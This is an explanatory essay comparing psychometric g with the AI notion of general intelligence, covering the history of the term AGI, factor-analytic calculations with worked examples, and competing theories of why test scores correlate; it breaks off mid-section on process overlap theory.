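# General intelligence (g) and whether artificial general intelligence is a coherent target for AI research

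## Two meanings of "general intelligence"

Psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the term "general intelligence" for different things. Psychologists mean a pattern in test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, written g, summarises that tendency. AI researchers mean the range of things that one system can do or learn to do. A machine with a wide enough range would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several large technology companies say they are trying to build. There is disagreement about how wide the range must be and what it should include. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) wrote that AI researchers hotly debate even whether the term AGI "means anything coherent at all".

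AI researchers have mostly debated the meaning of "general intelligence" without psychologists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds this surprising because psychology already had a definition, in which "general" refers to correlations between abilities and not just to the number of abilities. Readers who know the term from IQ testing will probably assume, wrongly, that it means the same thing in AGI.

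### Three claims under one name

The AI researchers' meaning contains two ideas, breadth and flexibility, and both are distinct from the positive manifold. The positive manifold is a claim about a population, that across many people, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Breadth and flexibility describe a single mind. A mind has breadth if it can already do many kinds of task. It has flexibility if it can handle situations where nobody says which skill to use, or where no ready skill fits and it has to combine old ones or learn something new.

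A positive manifold, breadth and flexibility can each occur without the other two. A school would have only a positive manifold if its fastest adders were also its best spellers but no pupil could do anything except add and spell by rote. A phone with two hundred apps and no means of choosing among them has only breadth. A crow that has hardly any skills but works out a latch it has never seen has only flexibility. People confuse the three because an ordinary adult has considerable breadth and flexibility and also belongs to a population with a positive manifold.

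A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it for vocabulary and arithmetic, researchers measure how far each person is above or below the average on each test, in units of that test's typical spread. They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products over everyone. People who are above average on both tests, or below average on both, raise the correlation, while people who are above average on one and below average on the other lower it. One person's scores therefore have no correlation, because there is no one to compare them with. The correlation also doesn't depend on how good anyone is in absolute terms, so it would stay the same if every pupil doubled their score on both tests.

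Psychologists treat g as a latent variable, a quantity they infer from correlations among other measurements because they can't measure it directly. An interviewer who can't see a household's bank statements can estimate its wealth in a similar way, by asking about cars, bedrooms and holidays and combining the correlated answers into a single score. Here something real, the money, lies behind the answers. A price index also sums up many numbers in one, but it doesn't cause the prices it summarizes. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who derived g from test scores in 1904, thought g was like the money, a kind of mental energy that lay behind the scores. Many researchers since have thought it is more like the index. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, report that the statistical factor, psychometric g, is fairly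 uncontroversial because the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among test scores, is so stable. The dispute is over causal g, a single real capacity that would explain the correlations.

In AI, most of the discussion now concerns language models. Developers train these models on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word, then usually train them further to make them useful. Predicting well takes more than grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that it also takes considerable knowledge of the world, and that a program trained on one narrow task therefore ends up with an open-ended set of uses (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*).

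Researchers compare models using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) likens to student exams. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. Krakauer sets the threshold at 90 percent, and the curve he fitted to the best MMLU scores over the years flattens at 94 percent. Saturation is a problem for both meanings of general intelligence, because researchers cannot use a saturated benchmark to find out which system can do more, and its scores differ too little to show much correlation.

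### Where the term AGI came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s saw little need for the word "general". They wanted to build thinking machines, and some expected that a machine with one impressive skill would have the others too. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect (quoted by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. By then, according to Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), mainstream AI researchers had long since moved from general-purpose systems to particular problems, partly because the original problem had proved so hard.

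The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races that Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. He added that these systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in such tasks.

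The phrase spread only after other people came up with it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. As he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found the alternatives worse. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

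Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* is dated 2007 but appeared at the end of November 2006. In the preface, they contrast AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. They loosely describe AGI as systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were created. This description includes both breadth and flexibility. Voss, one of the contributors, strongly emphasized flexibility. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), he wrote that the mark of a generally intelligent system is being able to acquire skills and apply them appropriately, whatever skills it already has.

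Not everyone welcomed the contrast with narrow AI. Mitchell told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, 2024) that researchers adopted the term AGI to return to the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative. In her view, it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on things like games, some of which later helped the field.

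The term "artificial general intelligence" came into use to set general-purpose systems apart from single-purpose programs, and its meaning does not come from the psychology of g. Goertzel does count the connection with the "g factor" among the term's strong points, and Wang writes that g inspired the concept. But Goertzel and Pennachin call the g-factor "quite controversial" in their opening chapter and say that human intelligence is "not all that general". Serpico and Frixione report that Wang and Goertzel, writing together, rapidly dismissed any connection between AGI research and psychometric g. Serpico and Frixione think this was premature, at least for projects that try to copy the mechanisms of the human mind. Wang's list of what people have meant by the G supports the dismissal. It includes solving every problem that humans can solve, solving every computable problem, and being able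 to attempt any problem that the system can represent. All of these describe what one system can do, and none involves a population or a correlation between scores.

For some years, AGI was a slightly disreputable research topic. About 40 researchers attended the first workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, where Goertzel realised how many of them had hidden their interest in the subject to protect their reputations. Annual conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009.

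Companies then adopted the term. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk near San Francisco on approaches to building AGI, and according to a magazine profile on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, he stalled before saying the word. That year he and several partners, including Legg, founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. OpenAI put AGI into its charter, defining it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek is also pursuing AGI. The meaning of AGI also changed. Mitchell notes that as machines kept failing to manipulate objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks, until the standard became what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That standard would exclude Gubrud's example of a mine. Musser reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was saying that, with its model Astra, AGI might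 have arrived or be imminent.

### What a coherent target would need

Goertzel mentions a paper in which Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats general intelligence as an essentially contested concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used that term for concepts such as art and democracy, whose users keep disputing the proper meaning while knowing that others dispute it too. The paper's example is the dispute that began in 2023, when researchers at Microsoft saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, so more test results would not have settled the dispute.

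Still, a term can have many definitions without being incoherent. Economists define poverty in several ways, and a government can sensibly aim to halve it once it has picked one. Researchers could aim at AGI under a particular definition only if that definition meets three conditions.

In AI research, "general intelligence" must have a meaning that applies to one system, because a laboratory wants to know whether the particular machine it has built qualifies. Psychometric g cannot be used to decide this, because it describes differences within a population, and a person's g score only gives their standing among the people tested. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) makes the related criticism that psychometric theories aim to explain why individuals' scores differ, and so contain rather little about what, if anything, sets human intelligence apart from that of other species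 or of machines. Researchers could test many AI systems and look for a positive manifold in their scores, but the result would describe the group rather than any single system.

Researchers also need to be able to tell whether last year's work brought them closer to AGI, not just recognise it on arrival. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, thought that tests of arrival might be relatively straightforward (a robot that graduates from university, for example) but that measures of partial progress were more controversial. A robot that fails all its exams could be close to earning a degree or far from it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that definitions nobody can assess have no practical use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent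 disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions, so two forecasters who name dates twenty years apart may expect much the same from the technology.

There also has to be some reason to think that the parts belong together. Without one, researchers who aim for a high total score across chess, tax law and folding laundry are just pursuing three separate targets. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an extreme weakness in a single area, such as memory, usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and it extends the same principle to AI systems. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, sees trade-offs between abilities. She told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly, but that the same rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. In her view, there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural.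 Her example is a trade-off within a child, so it does little to challenge the positive manifold, which concerns differences between people, but it does count against assuming that more of one ability must bring more of another. Machines also need not share the human pattern. Brain damage can take away a person's language and leave them able to do mathematics and play chess, whereas in language models, according to Agüera y Arcas, there is no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning.

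## How g is calculated from test scores

To calculate g, psychologists give a large group of people a set of different mental tests, called a battery. They convert each result into a standard score, which is its distance from the group average in standard deviations. They score every test so that higher is better (a short reaction time counts as a high score), and then correlate each test with each of the others. If the battery is varied and the group is reasonably mixed, all or nearly all of the correlations are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold. Finally, they look for one quantity that could account for the whole table of correlations, and this quantity is called psychometric g.

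Spearman's 1904 study covered 123 people, most of them children at two English schools. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested how finely the children could distinguish musical notes, shades of grey and small weights, and he had their teacher rank them by cleverness. At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he compared the boys' ear for pitch with their examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, and with their rank in music. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, all fifteen correlations between these six measures were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between pitch and music. Rank in music correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch.

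The correlations also followed a fairly regular order, in which every other measure correlated most strongly with classics and usually least with pitch and music. Spearman concluded that all six measures reflected one common factor to different degrees. He called the shared part g and the part specific to each test s (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021, *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*).

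Twenty-two boys are a very small sample, but hundreds of later studies have found the same pattern. De la Fuente and colleagues found it in UK Biobank, a large British health study in which between 11,000 and 332,000 people took each of seven short tests. All 21 correlations between the tests were positive, but they were much smaller than Spearman's, with an average of 0.23 and a minimum of 0.07, so a positive manifold can be fairly weak.

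### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea amounts to a simple equation for each test:

score = loading × g + specific part

The score and g are both in standard units. The loading is the correlation between the test and g. The specific part is everything the test doesn't share with the others, including skills that only this test requires and luck on the day. The model assumes each test's specific part is unrelated to g and to the specific parts of the other tests.

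Under this assumption, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A correlation is the average product of two standard scores, and multiplying the two tests' equations together gives four terms. One is the product of the two loadings times g squared, and the average of g squared is 1 because g is in standard units. The other three terms each multiply two uncorrelated quantities, so they average to zero.

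Suppose a battery has four tests: vocabulary, with a loading of 0.8, arithmetic (0.7), pattern puzzles (0.6) and digit memory (0.5), in which people repeat strings of numbers. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The full table is:

| | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
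| Pattern puzzles | | | 0.30 |

Researchers can observe the correlations but not the loadings, so they calculate the loadings from the correlations. With three tests, the square of vocabulary's loading is its correlation with arithmetic times its correlation with pattern puzzles, divided by the correlation between arithmetic and pattern puzzles: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. Using digit memory in place of pattern puzzles gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64 again. Estimates from real data rarely match exactly, so researchers use a computer program to find the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations.

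The model can fail, because correlations can all be positive without fitting any single set of loadings. In UK Biobank, seven loadings reproduced the 21 correlations well, with a typical error of about 0.02.

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the squared spread of its scores) that g accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent. They average 43.5 percent, which is the share of the battery's total variance that g accounts for. The other 56.5 percent is unrelated to g, even though g fully explains the correlations between the tests.

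To calculate a person's g score, psychologists add up their test scores, giving more weight to the tests that load more highly on g. With the best weights for the example, vocabulary counts more than three times as much as digit memory. The result is an estimate because the parts of the scores specific to each of the four tests don't cancel out completely. It correlates with the factor at about 0.89.

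### Factors and principal components

Many studies instead use the name g for the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) cites a review of published analyses in which 27 of the 55 exploratory ones took this component as g. Krakauer also defines psychometric g this way.

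In the four-test example, each standard score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. The first principal component has a variance (its eigenvalue) of about 2.27, which is 57 percent of the total. The factor accounted for only 43.5 percent of the total in the same data.

| | Loading on the factor | Loading on the component |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.79 |
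| Pattern puzzles | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Digit memory | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Share of total variance | 43.5% | 57% |

The two figures differ because a sum of test scores includes the specific part of each test, so someone who is very good at remembering digits, and at nothing else, still gets a higher total. Factor analysis counts only what the tests share. For example, four uncorrelated tests have no common factor, but their first component would still account for 25 percent of the variance, because any one of the tests accounts for that much by itself.

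The gap also depends on the number of tests in the battery. If every pair of tests correlates at the same value r, the factor's share of the variance is r, and the component's share is r plus (1 − r) divided by the number of tests. With r at 0.42, the component's share is about 15 percentage points larger than the factor's in a battery of four tests, but only 1.5 points larger in a battery of forty. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't make results from a study that reports components comparable with results from one that reports factors.

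Real batteries show gaps of the expected size. In UK Biobank, the factor accounted for 26.5 percent of the variance and the first component for 35.8 percent. Major drew many small batteries from one large set of tests and got averages of about 39 percent for factors and 51 percent for components. He also found that components inflate the lowest loadings most. The same happens in the example, where the loading for digit memory rises from 0.50 to 0.65 and the loading for vocabulary hardly changes.

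This partly explains why authors disagree about how much of the variance g usually accounts for. Krakauer gives 40 to 60 percent, but that figure is for the first principal component. De la Fuente and colleagues give about 25 to 50 percent for the g factor, depending on the people tested and the tests used.

### Broad abilities between g and the tests

Spearman's model assumes that any two tests have only g in common. If a researcher adds a synonyms test with a loading of 0.7 to the example, the model predicts that it will correlate with vocabulary at 0.56. If the actual correlation is 0.75, the two tests must share something else, presumably a knowledge of words. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that there are several separate abilities of this kind, such as verbal, numerical and spatial ability, and that a single factor hides them.

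Later researchers fitted both kinds of factor by repeating the procedure at a higher level. They first found group factors, each covering a cluster of similar tests. Because the group factors also correlate with one another, the researchers then fitted a further factor, g, to those correlations. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues did this with a battery of 14 tests and found five group factors, whose loadings on g ran from 0.50 for memory to 0.98 for numerical reasoning. In a hierarchy like this, a test's loading on g is its loading on the group factor times the group factor's loading on g, so a test that loads 0.8 on memory would load 0.4 on g.

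In a 1993 book, the American psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 data sets and sorted mental abilities into three levels: many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones in the middle and g at the top. Raymond Cattell had earlier distinguished fluid reasoning, which is used on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, and his student John Horn had added more broad abilities. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, describe how their work and Carroll's merged into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, whose other broad abilities include processing speed and short-term memory.

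Psychologists agree more about the hierarchy than about the broad abilities in its middle level. Major counts ten in CHC theory and says a study would need at least thirty tests to identify them all, whereas published studies cover between four and five abilities on average. He preferred a rival model with three broad abilities (verbal, perceptual and image rotation), which doesn't treat fluid reasoning or crystallised knowledge as separate abilities. It's also unclear which abilities are closest to g. Sarraf and colleagues note that fluid reasoning is usually the closest broad ability, and is sometimes indistinguishable from g, while the individual tests with the highest g loadings tend to measure knowledge, such as vocabulary.

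### Whether different batteries give the same g

Horn accepted the broad abilities but not the g above them. He thought g was a mixture of whatever tests a researcher chose, which would mean that it changes from one test battery to the next. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that he and Cattell argued against general intelligence mainly on those grounds.

Johnson and colleagues had already tested this prediction. They gave 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and such twins' relatives and spouses, three batteries by different designers, with 42 tests in all. One battery leaned towards verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another towards visual patterns, and the third was the widely used Wechsler test. The researchers fitted a separate g to each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. In *Still just 1 g* (2008), a follow-up with five batteries and 500 Dutch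 seamen, the correlations were at least 0.95 except for one battery of four puzzles of nearly the same type, whose g correlated with another battery's at only 0.77.

Horn's prediction therefore fails for long, varied batteries, though a narrow battery can still give a different g. These near-perfect correlations are between factors, after the model has removed the specific parts. The scores that people receive agree less well. Major compared first-component scores from small batteries with his best estimate of g from the full set of tests. The correlation averaged 0.93 for batteries of nine tests, 0.89 for five and 0.81 for three. In the three-test batteries, the loading of one test, in which people copy designs with blocks, ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 depending on the other two tests.

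Some agreement between g's also follows from arithmetic. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks showing that if many tests all correlate positively, any two sums of them with positive weights will correlate at close to 1, almost whatever the weights are. They used it to discount earlier studies that had extracted g from the same tests in different ways and found that the results matched. The theorem applies less directly to their own study, which compared different tests. They showed that broad batteries measure the same differences between people, but that could be true whether or not a single causal g produces those differences.

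### What g scores predict

De la Fuente and colleagues write that people's scores on cognitive tests are associated with their later educational performance, social and economic attainment, health and length of life. The link with education is the least surprising, because the tests often include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach. Researchers have long disagreed about how strong the link with work is.

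The best-known figure for the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance is 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998 from data that were already old. Sackett and other co-authors later revised the figure for twentieth-century data to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. The 0.51 estimate was 0.28 before corrections, so the 2023 figure is lower both because the recent studies found a weaker correlation and because *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* adjusted it by less.

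If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means that a worker in the top half on the test has a 57 percent chance of being in the top half on performance. At 0.51, the chance is 67 percent. A test with either correlation could be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but it would not predict one applicant's performance very well.

Researchers correct the correlation between test scores and job performance in two ways. The first correction allows for unreliable measures of performance. Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and this noise lowers the correlation. The second allows for range restriction. If a company hires only high scorers, its employees all have similar scores, so the test seems to predict performance less well among them than it would among all applicants.

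The dispute is mostly about the second correction, in studies that test people who already have the job. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues replied to critics that they favour correcting when the necessary information exists, but that the original studies often don't report how the employees were chosen. The critics answer that the spread of scores is on record for many of the older studies and is narrower than in the workforce at large, so leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. Several of them defended the use of cognitive tests in hiring and admissions in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

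The answer also depends on what counts as good performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* gives a correlation of 0.49 from older studies that used hands-on tests of sample work tasks, and 0.27 from those that used supervisors' ratings. Sackett objects that hands-on tests measure what people can do at their best, which may not be what they usually do. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things. For supervisors' ratings in today's jobs, an estimate in the 0.20s looks reasonable, though it would be higher if the critics are right about range restriction.

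### A measure of differences between people

Range restriction affects g itself as well as its predictions. Suppose the four-test example describes a whole town, and a college admits a group of students whose g has half the variance, while the parts specific to each test vary as much as before. Among the students, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic drops from 0.56 to 0.39, and the factor's share of the variance drops from 43.5 percent to 29, although neither the tests nor anyone's abilities have changed. The loadings and the share of variance describe a particular group taking particular tests, and they can differ in another group.

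A g score has no true zero point either. Zero in standard units is the average of the group. IQ scores move the average to 100, and most modern tests set the typical spread at 15 points, but this only relabels the scale, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The number also depends on the comparison group. Johnson and colleagues' volunteers averaged an IQ of 118.5 by the norms of 1955, but they would have averaged 100 by definition if they had been their own comparison group.

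A researcher could give the same four tests to a language model and score its answers on the human scale, but the total would be hard to interpret. A large vocabulary is evidence that a person is good at arithmetic only because the two abilities are correlated in people, which may not be true of machines.

Finally, g cannot measure an ability that everyone tested has to the same degree. Almost any adult can follow a simple story, recognise a friend's face or work out what someone is pointing at. If a battery consisted of tasks like these and everybody got full marks, the scores would not vary, so neither correlations nor g could be calculated.

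## Why test scores correlate

Causal g, a single capacity that helps people on every test, is only one possible explanation of the positive manifold. Test scores might instead correlate because each test requires many mental processes and different tests share some of them, or because growth in one ability during childhood promotes growth in others. These accounts of the mind are very different, but they can all produce the same correlations.

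### A single capacity

If Spearman's mental energy existed, people with more of it would do better on every test. Later psychologists looked for something measurable to replace it. Arthur Jensen, who became the leading defender of g, proposed the speed of mental operations, and others have suggested brain size or the efficiency of nerve signals.

Jensen thought of g as a property of the whole brain that affects every ability, not as an ability that people use when they solve a problem. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post in defence of g, quotes his analogy of two electric motors that run off one battery. Both motors slow when the battery runs down, but a fault in one motor does not affect the other.

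The analogy matters for explaining the effects of brain damage. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) points out that some patients lose spatial abilities and keep their verbal ones, while others show the reverse. This could hardly happen if people used one general ability for both kinds of task. It could happen in Jensen's version, where the damage breaks a motor but leaves the battery intact.

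Nobody has found the single underlying cause that Jensen's version of g requires. Very simple tasks, such as pressing a button quickly, correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, so they share less than a tenth of its variance. The condition of the brain's white matter, its long-distance wiring, explains about 10 percent of the differences in g. Tests of working memory, in which people hold information in mind while doing something else with it, correlate with intelligence at up to 0.80, but working memory is itself a mixture of several processes.

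Another proposal, the parieto-frontal integration theory, identifies g with a network that connects regions at the front of the brain with regions further back. Kovacs and Conway cite a 2007 review in which most of the brain-scanning studies found activity in these regions, but no region was active in all of them. The regions associated with g also depend partly on which tests researchers use. This is awkward for the theory, since the g factors from different broad test batteries are statistically almost identical.

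Changes in scores over time are also hard to explain by a single capacity. During the twentieth century, scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern, rose by up to 15 IQ points per generation. Scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. If a single capacity had increased, all of these scores should have risen substantially. Defenders of g can reply that the gains were in specific abilities, but Raven's test usually has one of the highest g loadings, so a large gain on it that was unrelated to g would be surprising.

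### Many small elements

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, used dice in 1916 to show that a general factor can appear without any general cause. In his sampling theory, the mind has a large pool of small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test uses a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 elements. The strength of each element varies across people with a variance of 1, and strength in one element does not predict strength in another. A test score is the sum of the strengths of the elements the test uses. Vocabulary uses 64 percent of the pool, arithmetic 49 percent, pattern puzzles 36 percent and digit memory 25 percent.

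Vocabulary therefore uses 6,400 elements and arithmetic uses 4,900. Since arithmetic's sample is random, it should include 49 percent of vocabulary's elements, or 3,136. Only these shared elements make the two scores vary together, and each adds one unit to their covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Because the elements are independent, each score's variance equals the number of elements it uses, so the standard deviations are the square roots of 6,400 and 4,900, which are 80 and 70. This gives a correlation of 3,136 / (80 × 70) = 0.56.

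The size of the pool cancels out, which leaves a simple rule:

correlation = √(first test's share × second test's share)

For vocabulary and arithmetic, this is √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 again. The other pairs work in the same way:

| Pair of tests | Shared elements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and pattern puzzles | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and digit memory | 1,600 | 0.40 |
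| Arithmetic and pattern puzzles | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic and digit memory | 1,225 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles and digit memory | 900 | 0.30 |

These are exactly the correlations that the one-factor model gave for the same four tests, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A researcher who had only the table would find that a single general factor fits the correlations perfectly, even though no general ability was built into the example. Only about 282 of the 10,000 elements take part in all four tests, and no element matters more than any other.

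The example assumes that the overlaps come out exactly as expected. The statistician Shalizi (2007) tried the idea with random draws in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth*. He simulated 1,000 people, 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests, with only three abilities common to all the tests. A single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance in the scores, and the data passed a standard check that one factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, the factor accounted for 29 percent on average.

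A person's total strength across the whole pool behaves like g in the model. Vocabulary correlates with this total at √0.64 = 0.8, which is its loading, and the same is true of the other tests. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model therefore effectively restates Spearman's ideas, and that Thomson himself disavowed it as a description of how the mind physically works. Tredoux is right about the statistics, but the total is only a sum. Two people can have the same total and hardly any strengths in common, and the only way to raise someone's total is to strengthen particular elements.

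Better statistics on the same scores won't show whether Thomson's or Spearman's model is right. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's theory after decades of neglect. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, reports that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of the brain.

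Other evidence does count against Thomson's model. In it, a test's loading depends only on how many elements the test uses, so narrow tests should have low loadings, yet Raven's matrices, which require almost no knowledge, have high ones. Similar tests should also share the most elements and so correlate most strongly. But according to Jensen, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate less strongly than vocabulary and copying designs with blocks. Brain damage that removes many of the elements one test uses should also lower scores on any test that correlates highly with it, but sometimes it doesn't. These objections are strong if tests sample elements at random, but weaker if some elements are much more widely used than others.

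### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, offered an explanation they called mutualism. They compared the mind to a lake. If a survey found that lakes with cleaner water also had more plants and more kinds of animal, biologists would not have to assume a hidden "lake quality" behind all three, because clean water helps plants and plants help animals. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory.

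Their model borrows an equation from population biology. For each ability i, with level xᵢ, the rate of growth is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The first part describes an ability that grows by itself. It grows quickly at first, at a speed set by aᵢ, and then levels off at a limit, Kᵢ, which stands for things like the size of the relevant brain system. The second part adds the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when

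xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so an ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the other abilities contribute.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's 16 limits independently, with an average of 3, so a high limit for one ability did not predict high limits for the others. They set every link between abilities at 0.05. With 15 other abilities contributing to each one, an average person's abilities level off at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. The final levels of different abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The correlations vanished when they set the links to zero.

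Such weak links can produce correlations of this size because there are so many of them. If one person's limit for memory is a point higher than another's, and their other limits are the same, then under the equation the first person ends up about 1.14 points ahead in memory and 0.19 points ahead in each of the other 15 abilities. An advantage of 0.19 is small, but each ability receives such advantages from all the others, and any two abilities receive mostly the same ones.

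In the mutualism model, as in Thomson's, people can reach the same overall level in different ways. One person may have an unusually high limit for memory, another for language, and a third may have no low limits. The model can also produce broad abilities. When van der Maas and colleagues set the links between abilities at 0.08 within each of four groups and 0.02 between groups, they got four group factors with a general factor above them.

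They also ran a version with causes more like Spearman's, in which the abilities did not help one another but their limits correlated at 0.5. The resulting scores looked almost the same. Patterns in childhood scores don't distinguish the two versions either. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at 18, while scores in later childhood predict adult scores fairly well. Mutualism produces this pattern because early scores depend on starting points and growth speeds that don't affect final levels, but the version with correlated limits produces it too.

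The main doubt about mutualism is whether abilities help one another this much. Kovacs and Conway find such strong transfer between unrelated abilities implausible. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a 2013 review by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, who found that working memory training produced short-lived gains in the trained skills and none in other abilities. This is only weak evidence against mutualism, because in the model, training that raises an ability but not its limit has no lasting effect, and the help from any one ability is small. A few weeks of exercises may also be a poor guide to what happens over a whole childhood. Still, the theory depends on these links, and van der Maas and colleagues assumed their strengths rather than measuring them. They write that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g.

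### Attention as a bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's explanation, process overlap theory, is a modern theory similar to Thomson's. They distinguish specialised processes, such as those for handling words or shapes, from executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress misleading responses. A vocabulary test and a spatial test may share no specialised processes, but both require executive ones. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) add that tests of the same ability also share specialised processes, which explains why similar tests form clusters.

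Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a question that asks which number comes after 2, 4, 8 and offers 9, 12, 14 or 20. Most people immediately think of 16, which isn't on the list, so they have to suppress it and look for another rule (the gaps grow by two, so the answer is 14). The arithmetic is easy, and suppressing the first idea is the hard part. Pattern puzzles and verbal analogies often need the same kind of control, which may be why scores on them correlate.

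In Thomson's model the elements add up, so strength in some makes up for weakness in others. In process overlap theory, this is true only within one kind of process. Across kinds, a person has to pass every part of a question, and the chances multiply:

chance of a correct answer = chance of passing the executive part × chance of passing the verbal part × …

A person's chance of getting each part of a question right follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is 50 percent when the person's scores on the relevant processes match the difficulty of that part, and it rises towards 100 percent as the scores exceed that difficulty.

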